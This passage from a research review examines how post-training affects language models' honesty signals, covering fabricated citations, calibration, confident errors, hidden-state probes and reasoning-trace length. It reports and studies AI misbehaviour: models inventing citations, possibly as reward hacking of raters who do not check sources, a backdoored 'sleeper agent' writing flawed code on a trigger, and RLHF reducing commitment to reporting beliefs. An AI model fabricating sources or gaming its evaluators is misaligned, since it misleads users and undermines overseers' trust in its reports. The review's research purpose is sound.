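so it is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. RLHF raised it from 0.379 to 0.665. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the facts so much as less committed to reporting them. But they acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The index would also rise if the model had simply learned to claim every feature, which would be a habit rather than a decision to mislead.

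Wen and colleagues looked for signs of deception in models' hidden states, using a probe trained on a model's "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it is a helpful AI. The probe detected flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993 in a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write such programs when a trigger appears. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than chance.

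The hidden states may still contain signs of the errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets the result as a failure to transfer from one task to another. If the model wasn't deceiving anyone, a probe for deception would have nothing to detect, even if the hidden states differed between right and wrong answers.

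## Fabricated citations across training stages

A fabricated citation gives a claim false support, and anyone can detect it by checking whether the source exists. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated, often with real authors' names attached to nonexistent titles. Another study found that GPT-3.5's citations in economics became less reliable as the prompts became more specialised.

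The obvious explanation for fabricated citations is that a model that can't recall a source writes something that resembles one. Training could also contribute if raters like answers with sources and don't look the sources up. Zain Naboulsi tested the second explanation in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* by comparing models before and after each stage of post-training, and registered the predictions publicly before querying any model.

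### Questions, prompts and checks

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. They fall into three equal groups:

- Well-known source: a source exists and many others cite it. The scientific papers in this group had at least 1,000 citations.
- Obscure source: a source exists but has only 2 to 49 citations, so a model has probably not memorised it.
- No source: Naboulsi invented the subject and searched several databases to confirm that nothing similar existed.

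Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, and the others added a request for at least two academic citations, a note that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, or a request for at least three detailed paragraphs. The last, length-matched prompt is a control, because asking for citations may also make answers longer, and longer answers have more room for citations. If asking for length raised fabrication as much as asking for citations did, length alone could explain the effect.

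The twelve models come from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family has a base model, a version after SFT, a version after DPO, and a final version, which for Tülu is the one after RLVR.

A program looked up each citation in databases of papers and court cases, and a language model with web search judged the ones the program couldn't confirm. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation, and counted answers without citations as clean. The results therefore show how often models write fake citations, not how often their answers are wrong.

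These checks make many mistakes. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand and found that the process caught 78% of the fakes, and that 78% of the citations it called fake were fake. Of 20 citations that the databases had supposedly confirmed, 8 were fake, so Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 such citations before running the main analysis. The rates below include this correction. The judge also became more likely to call citations fake partway through the study, but this did not appear to affect some training stages more than others. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

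### The rise after post-training

On questions with an obscure source, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fake citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the increase had already appeared after SFT. With all questions included, the odds of fabrication were 10 times the base level after SFT, 17 times after DPO, and still 17 times at the end. The raw rates follow the same course in each family:

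| | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B: any citation | 21% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| Tülu 8B: fake citation | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Tülu 70B: any citation | 19% | 67% | 84% | 84% |
| Tülu 70B: fake citation | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| OLMo 13B: any citation | 5% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 13B: fake citation | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |

SFT accounts for 60% to 68% of the rise in fake citations, and DPO for nearly all the rest. This matters for the reward explanation because SFT uses example answers, not ratings. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes how imitation alone could cause such a rise. If the examples state facts that the base model never learned, copying them teaches it to make plausible claims beyond its knowledge.

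The base models rarely cited anything, so their low rates of fake citations don't show that their citations were reliable. Dividing the rate of fake citations by the rate of any citation roughly estimates how often an answer with citations contained a fake one. For OLMo, this share was about 62% before post-training and 64% after. For Tülu 70B, it was 48% both times. Only Tülu 8B got clearly worse, going from 44% to 66%.

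In two of the three families, post-training made citations far more common, but answers with citations were not much more likely than before to contain a fake one. The comparison isn't exact, because base and final models may cite sources on different questions, and Tülu's citing answers contained more citations after post-training. But it suggests that citations were already a poor sign of a real source in the base models, before post-training put them in most answers.

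### Asking for citations

The largest effect in the study came from changing the prompt. For post-trained models, a request for citations raised the estimated rate of fabrication from 34% to 74%. The length-matched prompt raised it to only 45%, so length can't explain most of the increase. The difference between the citation prompt and the length-matched prompt was 28 points with the correction for missed fakes and 13 points without it.

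For base models, the same request lowered the rate from 9% to 0.8%. These models often just repeated the prompt, and they mostly stopped citing when asked for citations.

The effect of each prompt also depended on the kind of question. These are the raw rates of fabrication for all twelve models together:

| | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty allowed | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
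| Well-known source | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Obscure source | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| No source | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

Surprisingly, asking for citations increased fabrication most where a famous source existed, possibly because the prompt required at least two citations. A model that can recall the famous paper still needs a second and may invent one.

On questions with no source, asking for a long answer produced more fake citations than asking for citations did. The coefficients of Naboulsi's statistical model imply the same for post-trained models alone. The long-answer control therefore rules out length as the main cause of fake citations only on questions that have a source.

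The allowed-uncertainty column is the most relevant to whether models can signal that they lack a source. According to the same coefficients, this prompt cut the odds of fabrication in post-trained models by about a third on questions with a well-known source, and by about 90% on the other two kinds. The models seem to have some information about which questions they can't support, and to use it when a single sentence in the prompt allows uncertainty. But they may instead have followed a cruder rule, such as leaving out citations whenever a question looks unfamiliar, and the study can't distinguish the two.

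### The failed prediction

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions with an obscure source. A model usually can't recall such a source, but an invented citation can seem plausible because a real source exists. If models had learned to fabricate citations when doing so was likely to be rewarded, fabrication should have risen most on these questions.

With each training stage, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast on these questions as on questions with a well-known source (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is no clear difference. On questions with no source, the odds grew only 0.70 times as fast, perhaps because the rate was already high.

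This result was hard to interpret at first because Naboulsi had run only 12 of the 23 planned models, which left a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three more models from the plan: a different post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-72B. That raised the chance of detection to 83%, and the ratio fell to 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01. If anything, fabrication rose a little less steeply on questions with an obscure source, which fits a general increase in citing better than a learned response to hard questions.

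With fifteen models, asking for citations still raised the rate of fake citations in post-trained models from 35% to 75%, but the drop in base models did not replicate. The Qwen base model wrote fake citations in 48% of its answers to the question alone and in 72% when the prompt asked for citations, much like a post-trained model. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Qwen's developers may have included instructions and replies in its pretraining text, in which case "base" would mean something different for Qwen than for Llama or OLMo.

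### Whether evaluators reward citations

The reward explanation requires evaluators to prefer answers with citations, including fake ones. Naboulsi built a simple preference model that used only four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their format, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the venues looked. Naboulsi trained it on Tülu answers, half of them from post-trained models, then used it to compare answers from OLMo's base and final versions. It chose the final version's answer in 86% of pairs.

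Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. When Naboulsi kept only pairs whose counts differed by at most one, the figure fell to 79%. But base models average 0.09 citations per answer, so in many of these pairs one answer had a single citation and the other had none. With equal counts, the figure was 52%, and 856 of the 904 pairs were ties. The model therefore hardly responded to how scholarly the citations looked.

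This shows that a crude evaluator could favour the models that fabricate more, but not that the evaluators used in actual training do, since the preference model apparently learned from which kind of model wrote an answer rather than from human ratings.

Studies of human ratings have found mixed results. In *Search Arena* (2025), users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as those that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In *SciArena* (2025), researchers who rated answers to scientific questions were only slightly influenced by the number of citations, and they preferred citations that matched the claims.

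Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, controlling for length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. They also ran four language models as judges. Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one trained as a reward model, penalised the number of citations even more (12.8 points) but rewarded variety (7.0 points). A list of invented sources would still count as varied if each were cited once.

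Casual users probably reward citations without checking them, while experts with access to the sources don't reward answers just for having more citations. It is usually unknown which group a given model's raters resemble.

### Experiments that change the reward

Naboulsi compared finished checkpoints and couldn't vary the reward, but two smaller experiments did. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correctness. The average number of citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61. The share of responses that gave a "yes" or "no" in the required form fell from 90% to 11%, at least partly because responses reached the length limit first.

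Sahoo and Shenk checked only whether the citations had a plausible form, not whether the cases existed. Their experiment therefore shows that rewarding citations produces more of them, but not how many of the extra ones were fake.

*Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project by Goyal, trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about COVID with a reward of +1 for each reference that existed and −2 for each fake one. An automatic search of two databases checked whether each reference existed. After training, the share of fake references in the model's answers to 40 other medical questions fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of references per answer hardly changed (7.2 before, 7.7 after), so the model didn't improve its score by citing less.

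The model's hedging barely changed despite the improvement. Phrases such as "may" and "further research" appeared 4.2 times per 1,000 characters before training and 4.1 times after. The reward covered only whether a source existed, so the model could still cite a real paper that did not support its claim. On one niche question, it began to drift towards famous papers on other topics.

These experiments show that a reward can change both how often a model cites sources and how often those sources are real. They do not show whether the rewards used for Tülu and OLMo had either effect.

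### The case for simple instruction-following

Naboulsi acknowledges that there may be no exploited reward. Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and if someone asks for two citations when the model can't recall any, following the instruction means making them up. The length-matched prompt doesn't rule out this explanation, because it controls for length but not for instruction-following.

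Several of the results favour this explanation. Most of the rise came with SFT, which teaches models to follow instructions but uses no reward. Post-trained models also responded strongly to the note that allowed uncertainty, as one would expect if they follow instructions in general. Fabrication rose about as much on questions with a well-known source as on those with an obscure one.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models list references on 50 computer science topics in a fixed format, so the models had no way to avoid citing. When asked for 15 references, the base version of Qwen3-30B gave a correct title 33% of the time and the post-trained version 34%. Every detail was correct in only 2% and 3% of references, respectively. Post-training hardly changed what the model could recall. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but it fits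 the finding that Tülu 70B and OLMo, when they cited at all, were about as likely to include a fake before post-training as after.

Instruction-following can't easily explain all the fabricated citations. Post-trained models wrote fake citations in 34% of their answers even when they weren't explicitly asked for citations, although the questions concern specific sources and may prompt citations anyway. In the fifteen-model analysis, when Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the extra effect of the request on post-trained models shrank from an odds ratio of 6.8 to 2.3 but didn't disappear. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the request itself changes the number of citations.

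The two explanations are also compatible. DPO accounted for more than a third of the rise in each family, and it trains on preferences that may favour both following instructions and citing sources. The evidence so far suggests that post-training mainly teaches models that a good answer has citations, without giving them more sources to cite. Measuring how much the practice of approving citations without checking them adds to this would require an experiment that varies the reward within a full training pipeline.

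### Signs of fabrication in hidden states

Naboulsi also used two probes to look for signs of fake citations in Tülu 8B's hidden states. The first, a general truthfulness probe trained on 4,026 true and false statements, distinguished true statements from false ones well, with an AUROC of 0.947. On 4,587 of the model's own citations, about half of them fake, it scored 0.434. This was no better than chance, since probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625. No layer of the model gave a score above 0.528.

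Naboulsi trained the second probe on half the citations and tested it on the other half, which came from different questions. The probe scored 0.886. The hidden states therefore contain information about which citations are fake, but a general truth probe doesn't detect it.

The citation probe might only have learned to recognise hard questions. To check, Naboulsi trained a second probe to predict question difficulty and used its output to detect fabricated citations, which gave a score of 0.522. On questions with an obscure source or no source, the citation probe scored 0.895 and the difficulty probe 0.530.

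This control is weak because Naboulsi measured difficulty by how many of four base-model answers contained any citation, and base models seldom cite even on easy questions. Other properties of a question could help the probe more. Across all twelve models, 58% of medical citations were fake but only 31% of legal ones, so predicting from subject area alone would give an AUROC of about 0.61. This is well below the probe's 0.886, but the probe may also have recognised the invented questions by their style. Testing it separately within each subject and kind of question would show whether it relies on these properties.

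Naboulsi also couldn't afford the computing power to run the main test on a 70-billion-parameter model, as planned, and had to quantise even the 8B model, storing its weights with less precision. Naboulsi cautions that the result doesn't show that the model knows a citation is fake. The probe could be responding to something simpler, such as whether a title is familiar from the training data. In that case the probe would still give a useful warning, but its result wouldn't be evidence of deception.

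Chen and colleagues found that such signals can be very specific. They trained separate probes on Qwen2.5-32B to detect errors in authors, titles, years, venues and DOIs (the codes that identify papers online). The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on new topics when tested on their own part of a reference, but only 0.46 to 0.59 when tested on another part. A probe that detects invented authors is therefore nearly useless for invented titles, which makes the failure of a general truthfulness probe less surprising.

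Chen and colleagues also tested whether these signals help cause the errors. They switched off 224 neurons whose activity correlated with false titles. The share of correct titles rose from 76% to 83%, while switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 60%. The test covered only about 100 references, so the gain amounts to six or seven titles. Quadrupling the neurons' activity cut the share to 5%, but it also ruined the accuracy of the authors, years and DOIs, so it may simply have disrupted the model.

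## Answer probabilities before and after post-training

Post-training makes plain statements and citations more common, and it may also change the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. When asked for the capital of Switzerland, a model that stops writing "I think" may still divide its probability between "Bern" and "Zurich" as it did before. Software that reads the probabilities could then detect doubt that readers can't see. If post-training also moves nearly all the probability onto one answer, doubt becomes harder to detect from the probabilities too.

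Two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are early evidence that post-training makes a model's answer probabilities less reliable. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter from A to D. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often each choice was right, but the match was much worse in the post-trained model. The plots cover one model and part of one benchmark, and they don't show which stage of post-training caused the change.

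### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Base models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next). Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, but the first is right only 60% of the time. Its loss is

−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 makes the model calibrated and cuts the loss to 0.673, the lowest possible value. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a simple version of this, in which rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss if there is any mismatch.

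If the model in the example is instead rewarded for right answers, it gets the most reward by giving the first answer every time, which leaves it 100% confident and 60% accurate. So a reward can cause overconfidence even if it depends only on whether the answer is right.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. In more than 650 tests, they drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many instruct models, the post-trained versions that developers release for general use, were overconfident. Post-training isn't the only cause of miscalibration, since base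 models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned before answering.

SFT also minimises cross-entropy, so by this argument it should do less harm than preference training. In one series of Mistral models, the base and SFT versions were indeed better calibrated than the DPO version. But *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that ECE on trivia questions was higher by 0.015 and 0.073 in two models trained with SFT alone, and lower by 0.026 in a model trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. The harm from each stage probably depends on the training data as well as the method.

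### Miscalibrated but still informative

Overconfident models may still be less confident when they are wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that dividing an RLHF model's logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three different tests. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token and then converts into probabilities. If two options have logits that differ by 5, the better one has a probability of 0.99 before the adjustment and 0.88 after it. With two options, the adjustment changes every confidence level but not the order of the answers from most to least doubtful. RLHF had therefore apparently exaggerated the model's confidence but left its answers in roughly the right order.

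In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) reached a similar conclusion after testing 14 post-trained models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most of the models were overconfident, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. But the probability a model gave its chosen letter predicted errors better in more accurate models, with an average AUROC of 0.52 for Falcon 7B, 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. The study included no base models, so post-training may still have removed some information about correctness.

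### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that the damage is more serious. They gave 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to five base models and their instruct versions, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote the most likely token at every step. As a measure of confidence, they took the average token probability of an answer with *T* tokens:

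average token probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T)^(1/*T*)

This is a geometric mean, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99 average 0.96. Huang and colleagues call an error confident if the average is at least 0.95. The table gives their results for base and instruct models, with the middle column calculated from their counts.

| Model | Confident errors | Confident answers that are wrong | ECE |
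|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the instruct models were confident more often in general. Llama's confident right answers, for example, rose from 1,406 to 4,996. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose less, by a factor of three to ten, but that is still a large increase for anyone who relies on answers above the threshold.

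The threshold is also less strict than it sounds, because the average token probability isn't the probability of the whole answer. If a name has three tokens and the last two are certain once the first is chosen, the average reaches 0.95 when the first token has a probability of 0.86. A calibrated model could get up to 14% of such answers wrong, so the error rates of Llama and Mistral-Nemo don't prove overconfidence, though those of the other three models probably do.

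Between 84% and 95% of the instruct models' errors were still below the 0.95 threshold. Based on the counts, sorting answers by this threshold alone gives an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77 for the instruct models and 0.56 to 0.62 for the base models. A lower threshold would suit the base models better, so this difference doesn't mean that post-training improved the signal. The instruct models' results are consistent with Plaut and colleagues' finding that the probabilities of post-trained models still help to identify errors.

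### Problems with the counts

The exact size of the increase is uncertain because Huang and colleagues' figures conflict. The Llama-3.1-8B base model has 38 confident errors in the main comparison, 23 in the results by dataset and 63 in the comparison of training stages. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in the main comparison but 10-fold in the results by dataset.

The results conflict even on whether post-training raises or lowers accuracy. Llama's accuracy falls from 55% to 46% in the main comparison. In the results by dataset, it rises from 32% to 43% on PopQA and from 49% to 62% on TriviaQA. Different prompts may explain some of these conflicts, but Huang and colleagues don't reconcile them. Confident errors increase many times over in every version of the results, so the finding that they increase sharply is more reliable than any specific multiple.

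Huang and colleagues also tested whether the cause was the chat template, the fixed markers and instructions that surround a user's message. They gave three instruct models the questions without the template and counted confident errors again.

| Model | Base | Instruct with template | Instruct without template | Share of the rise that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
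| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Without the template, the instruct models still made 13.7, 6.0 and 4.1 times as many confident errors as their base models. Huang and colleagues' introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral, but a later passage gives 4.1 to 13.7, which matches the counts. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral and most of it for the other two, so the counts don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the models' weights account for "the vast majority" of the increase.

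The comparison is also flawed because the base models and the stripped instruct models received different prompts, although Huang and colleagues describe them as identical. Only the base models' prompt included two worked examples and an instruction to give just the name. Without these, an instruct model may write a full sentence, which tends to lower its average token probability, so the test may underestimate the effect of the weights. It shows that both the weights and the template matter, but not how much each contributes.

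### The increase at each training stage

Huang and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, one of the model families from Naboulsi's citation study, to separate the effects of each training stage. The model's answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so answer length can't explain much of any difference between stages.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
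| Confident errors | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Share of the total rise | – | 25% | 46% | 29% |
| Confident answers that are wrong | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |
| First-token entropy | 3.63 | 2.82 | 2.15 | 1.94 |

First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible first tokens of the answer. A value of 3.63 corresponds to an even choice among about 38 tokens, and 1.94 to an even choice among about 7.

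DPO added the largest number of confident errors, although SFT multiplied them by the largest factor (4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for RLVR). Most of the rise in fake citations, however, came from SFT, so learning to cite sources and becoming more certain of an answer may be largely separate effects of post-training. RLVR also increased confident errors, even though it rewards only correct answers. One would expect this if a reward favours giving the most likely answer every time.

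A second series, based on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall probably reflects style, because the SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and each word that could have been different lowers the average probability. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 vs. 1,341).

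Huang and colleagues point out that first-token entropy fell at both stages, from 3.15 to 1.98 to 0.70, and treat this as a measure that length can't distort. But if a model usually begins its answers with "The", its first-token entropy can be low even when its probability is spread over many possible names after that word. The measure is more convincing for Tülu, whose answers were short.

### Agreement between repeated answers

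Sampling several answers avoids this problem because it compares meanings rather than words. Semantic entropy, the best-known method of this kind, has three steps. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten. A second model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Bern" and "It's Bern" count as one answer. Finally, the entropy of the groups is

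semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(group) × ln *p*(group)

where, in the simplest version, *p*(group) is the group's share of the answers. If all ten answers mean "Bern", the semantic entropy is 0. If seven mean "Bern" and three mean "Zurich", it is 0.61.

According to Huang and colleagues, semantic entropy identified errors with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in instruct models. That would mean post-training had removed almost all of the signal that sampling uses to detect errors. However, they don't break these figures down by model or dataset, and their detailed tests are narrower. From each of two instruct models, they took 500 right and 500 wrong answers, all with an average token probability of at least 0.95, and measured how well agreement between ten samples separated the right answers from the wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B.

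When a model gives each token a probability near 1, it usually repeats its answer when sampled again, whether the answer is right or wrong. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the two models repeated about 70% of their confident errors. Restricting a test to confident answers therefore removes most of the variation that sampling relies on.

The detailed results are also inconsistent. For Qwen, Huang and colleagues report that agreement between samples could catch 95% of the errors without flagging any correct answers. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.95, but they report 0.52, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

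Sampling can also work well after post-training. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reports an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, and between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family. All the models were chat or instruct versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. The tests included all of a model's errors, not only the confident ones, so these results are compatible with the earlier ones if sampling detects many ordinary errors but few of those that a model repeats with near certainty. The tests didn't include base models, however, so sampling may have worked even better before post-training.

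More recent methods are designed to measure uncertainty even when the sampled answers agree. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use logits directly, because converting them into probabilities discards their overall size. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with the token probabilities of all sampled answers, but consistently confident errors remain difficult to detect.

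Asking a model to admit doubt sometimes reveals more than sampling its answers. Huang and colleagues told four models to answer "I do not know" if they weren't completely confident, then tested them on equal numbers of confident right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B, the instruction removed 75% of the errors but also 35% of the right answers, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70. For Mistral-7B, it removed only 8% of the errors and 3% of the right answers. At least in Qwen, some information about errors could affect the text even when the original answer had a probability close to 1.

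### Reading guesses from earlier layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each updating the hidden state. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the hidden state into logits for the next token. The logit lens applies that matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, as if those layers were the last. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to find where confident errors arise.

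In Mistral-7B, the top two tokens had nearly equal logits through the first 26 of 32 layers. The gap then grew to more than 4 points within about three layers. The pattern was nearly the same for confident right answers and confident wrong ones. The instruct model reached its final token at layer 27.3 on average when it was right and at layer 28.4 when it was wrong.

Sometimes the right answer ranked high until the later layers. When Qwen3-8B wrongly named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan, with an average token probability of 0.987, the first token of "Regina" ranked second at layer 16 but fourteenth just before the final layer. For obscure facts, the right answer usually ranked much lower, which suggests that the model had never learned it or couldn't retrieve it.

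Huang and colleagues conclude that the internal representations of a confident error contain "no early warning signal", but their evidence doesn't establish this. First, they selected both groups for high final confidence, so similar growth in the last layers is partly a result of the selection. Second, the logit lens shows only which next token an intermediate state favours. The hidden state could encode that a name is unfamiliar without favouring any particular answer, and the lens would not show this.

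Huang and colleagues found some of this information directly with trained probes. On 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident errors, the probes' AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.82 from layer 16 onwards.

### Limiting the margin in DPO

Huang and colleagues blame part of the overconfidence on the DPO loss, which has no point at which the model is confident enough. For each pair of training answers, DPO compares the model with its version before this training and computes a margin:

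*m* = β × (change in ln probability of the preferred answer − change in ln probability of the rejected one)

The loss is ln(1 + exp(−*m*)). It keeps falling as *m* grows, so training always pushes the two answers further apart, but the push weakens to about 2% of its maximum strength at *m* = 3.8.

Their alternative, bounded dynamic margin DPO, replaces *m* with the smaller of *m* and a ceiling. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it no longer affects training. The ceiling is lower when the earlier version of the model was less certain:

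ceiling = 3.8 × exp(−entropy ÷ ln(vocabulary size))

In practice, the ceiling may not vary much. Mistral has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and an average first-token entropy of about 0.9 on the test questions, which gives a ceiling of 3.5. In a pilot test with 2,000 questions, standard DPO produced 153 confident errors, compared with 142 for a fixed ceiling and 138 for the default variable ceiling.

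The main experiment trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for up to ten passes through 3,000 preference pairs. After eight passes, the model made 1,559 confident errors with the ceiling and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35%. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The ceiling therefore helps mostly by preventing damage from prolonged training. The accuracy of standard DPO also fell during prolonged training, from 47.6% to 43.8%.

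The ceiling doesn't restore a base model's calibration either. Ten passes with the ceiling reduced the instruct model's confident errors only from 1,615 to 1,480. The Mistral base model made 63 or 97, depending on which count is right.

Other repairs target calibration directly. In one experiment in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), ECE was 0.195 after DPO, 0.113 after a temperature adjustment and 0.024 after further fine-tuning designed to improve calibration. But when the model was trained only for calibration, it reached an ECE near zero by guessing at random, with 25% accuracy.

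## Length and hesitation words in reasoning traces

A three-word answer leaves little room for signs of uncertainty. A reasoning model writes a trace before it answers, often thousands of words long, in which it tries an approach, checks its steps and sometimes starts again. When the model doesn't know the answer, the trace may be longer than usual or contain more words like "wait" and "maybe".

### Trace length and errors

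In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer traces lead to wrong answers more often. They compared four reasoning models with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same family and size. Each model reasoned through 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, mostly multiple-choice exams and trivia, and stated its confidence in each answer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the datasets and three ways of asking for confidence. The last column is the AUROC for the sum of trace length and stated confidence, after putting both on the same scale.

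| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| R1-Distill | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| iw-SFT | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |

In the reasoning models, trace length predicted errors about as well as stated confidence did, and the two together predicted them better than either alone. Even when OpenThinker2 stated the same confidence in two answers, the one with the longer trace was less likely to be right. Length also worked about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

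The averages combine datasets with very different results. For OpenThinker2, the AUROC of length was about 0.61 on graduate-level exam questions and 0.84 on trivia. Length tended to do worst on the hardest questions, where a warning would be most useful.

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training creates the signal, which they say is absent in the model they started from, Qwen2.5-Instruct. That seems too strong, because an AUROC of 0.60 is above chance and the model reached 0.76 on trivia with one of the prompts. They also call it the "base model", although it had already been through post-training. The comparison therefore shows the effect of training a chat model to reason, not of post-training as a whole.

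Some of the signal may also come from the limit of 4,096 tokens on each output. A trace that hits the limit before reaching an answer is long and wrong regardless of how confident the model was. The limit is unlikely to explain all of the signal, though. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) excluded unfinished answers, and length still had an average AUROC of 0.69 across three newer reasoning models and four benchmarks.

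### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Three of the four reasoning models learned to reason only by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. The fourth, Skywork-OR1, is R1-Distill after further training with reinforcement learning, which raised the AUROC of length from 0.672 to 0.715. The other two imitation-trained models scored higher than both without reinforcement learning, so imitation seems to account for much of the signal. But DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the pattern these models imitated may have originated in that training.

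Reinforcement learning could link length to error even if the model's uncertainty plays no part. In GRPO, a common method for RLVR, the model writes several answers to a problem, and each gets an advantage that is positive if it did better than the others and negative if it did worse. GRPO then divides the advantage by the length of the answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.002 for a 500-token answer but only 0.0002 for a 5,000-token one. Training would therefore favour longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the right ones.

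To test this, Devic and colleagues trained a smaller chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. The AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the division doesn't explain the increase. Both increases were small; about 200 steps of training on mathematics apparently did little to make length informative on other subjects. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and to 0.569 with Dr. GRPO.

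### Models that were never trained to reason

Althoubi, who found that reasoning makes repeated errors more common, also measured the AUROC of output length in eight models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the AUROC averaged 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training, had the highest value, 0.929. Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off, and turning reasoning on raised the AUROC only from 0.838 to 0.868 in the 8B model and from 0.854 to 0.865 in the 32B model.

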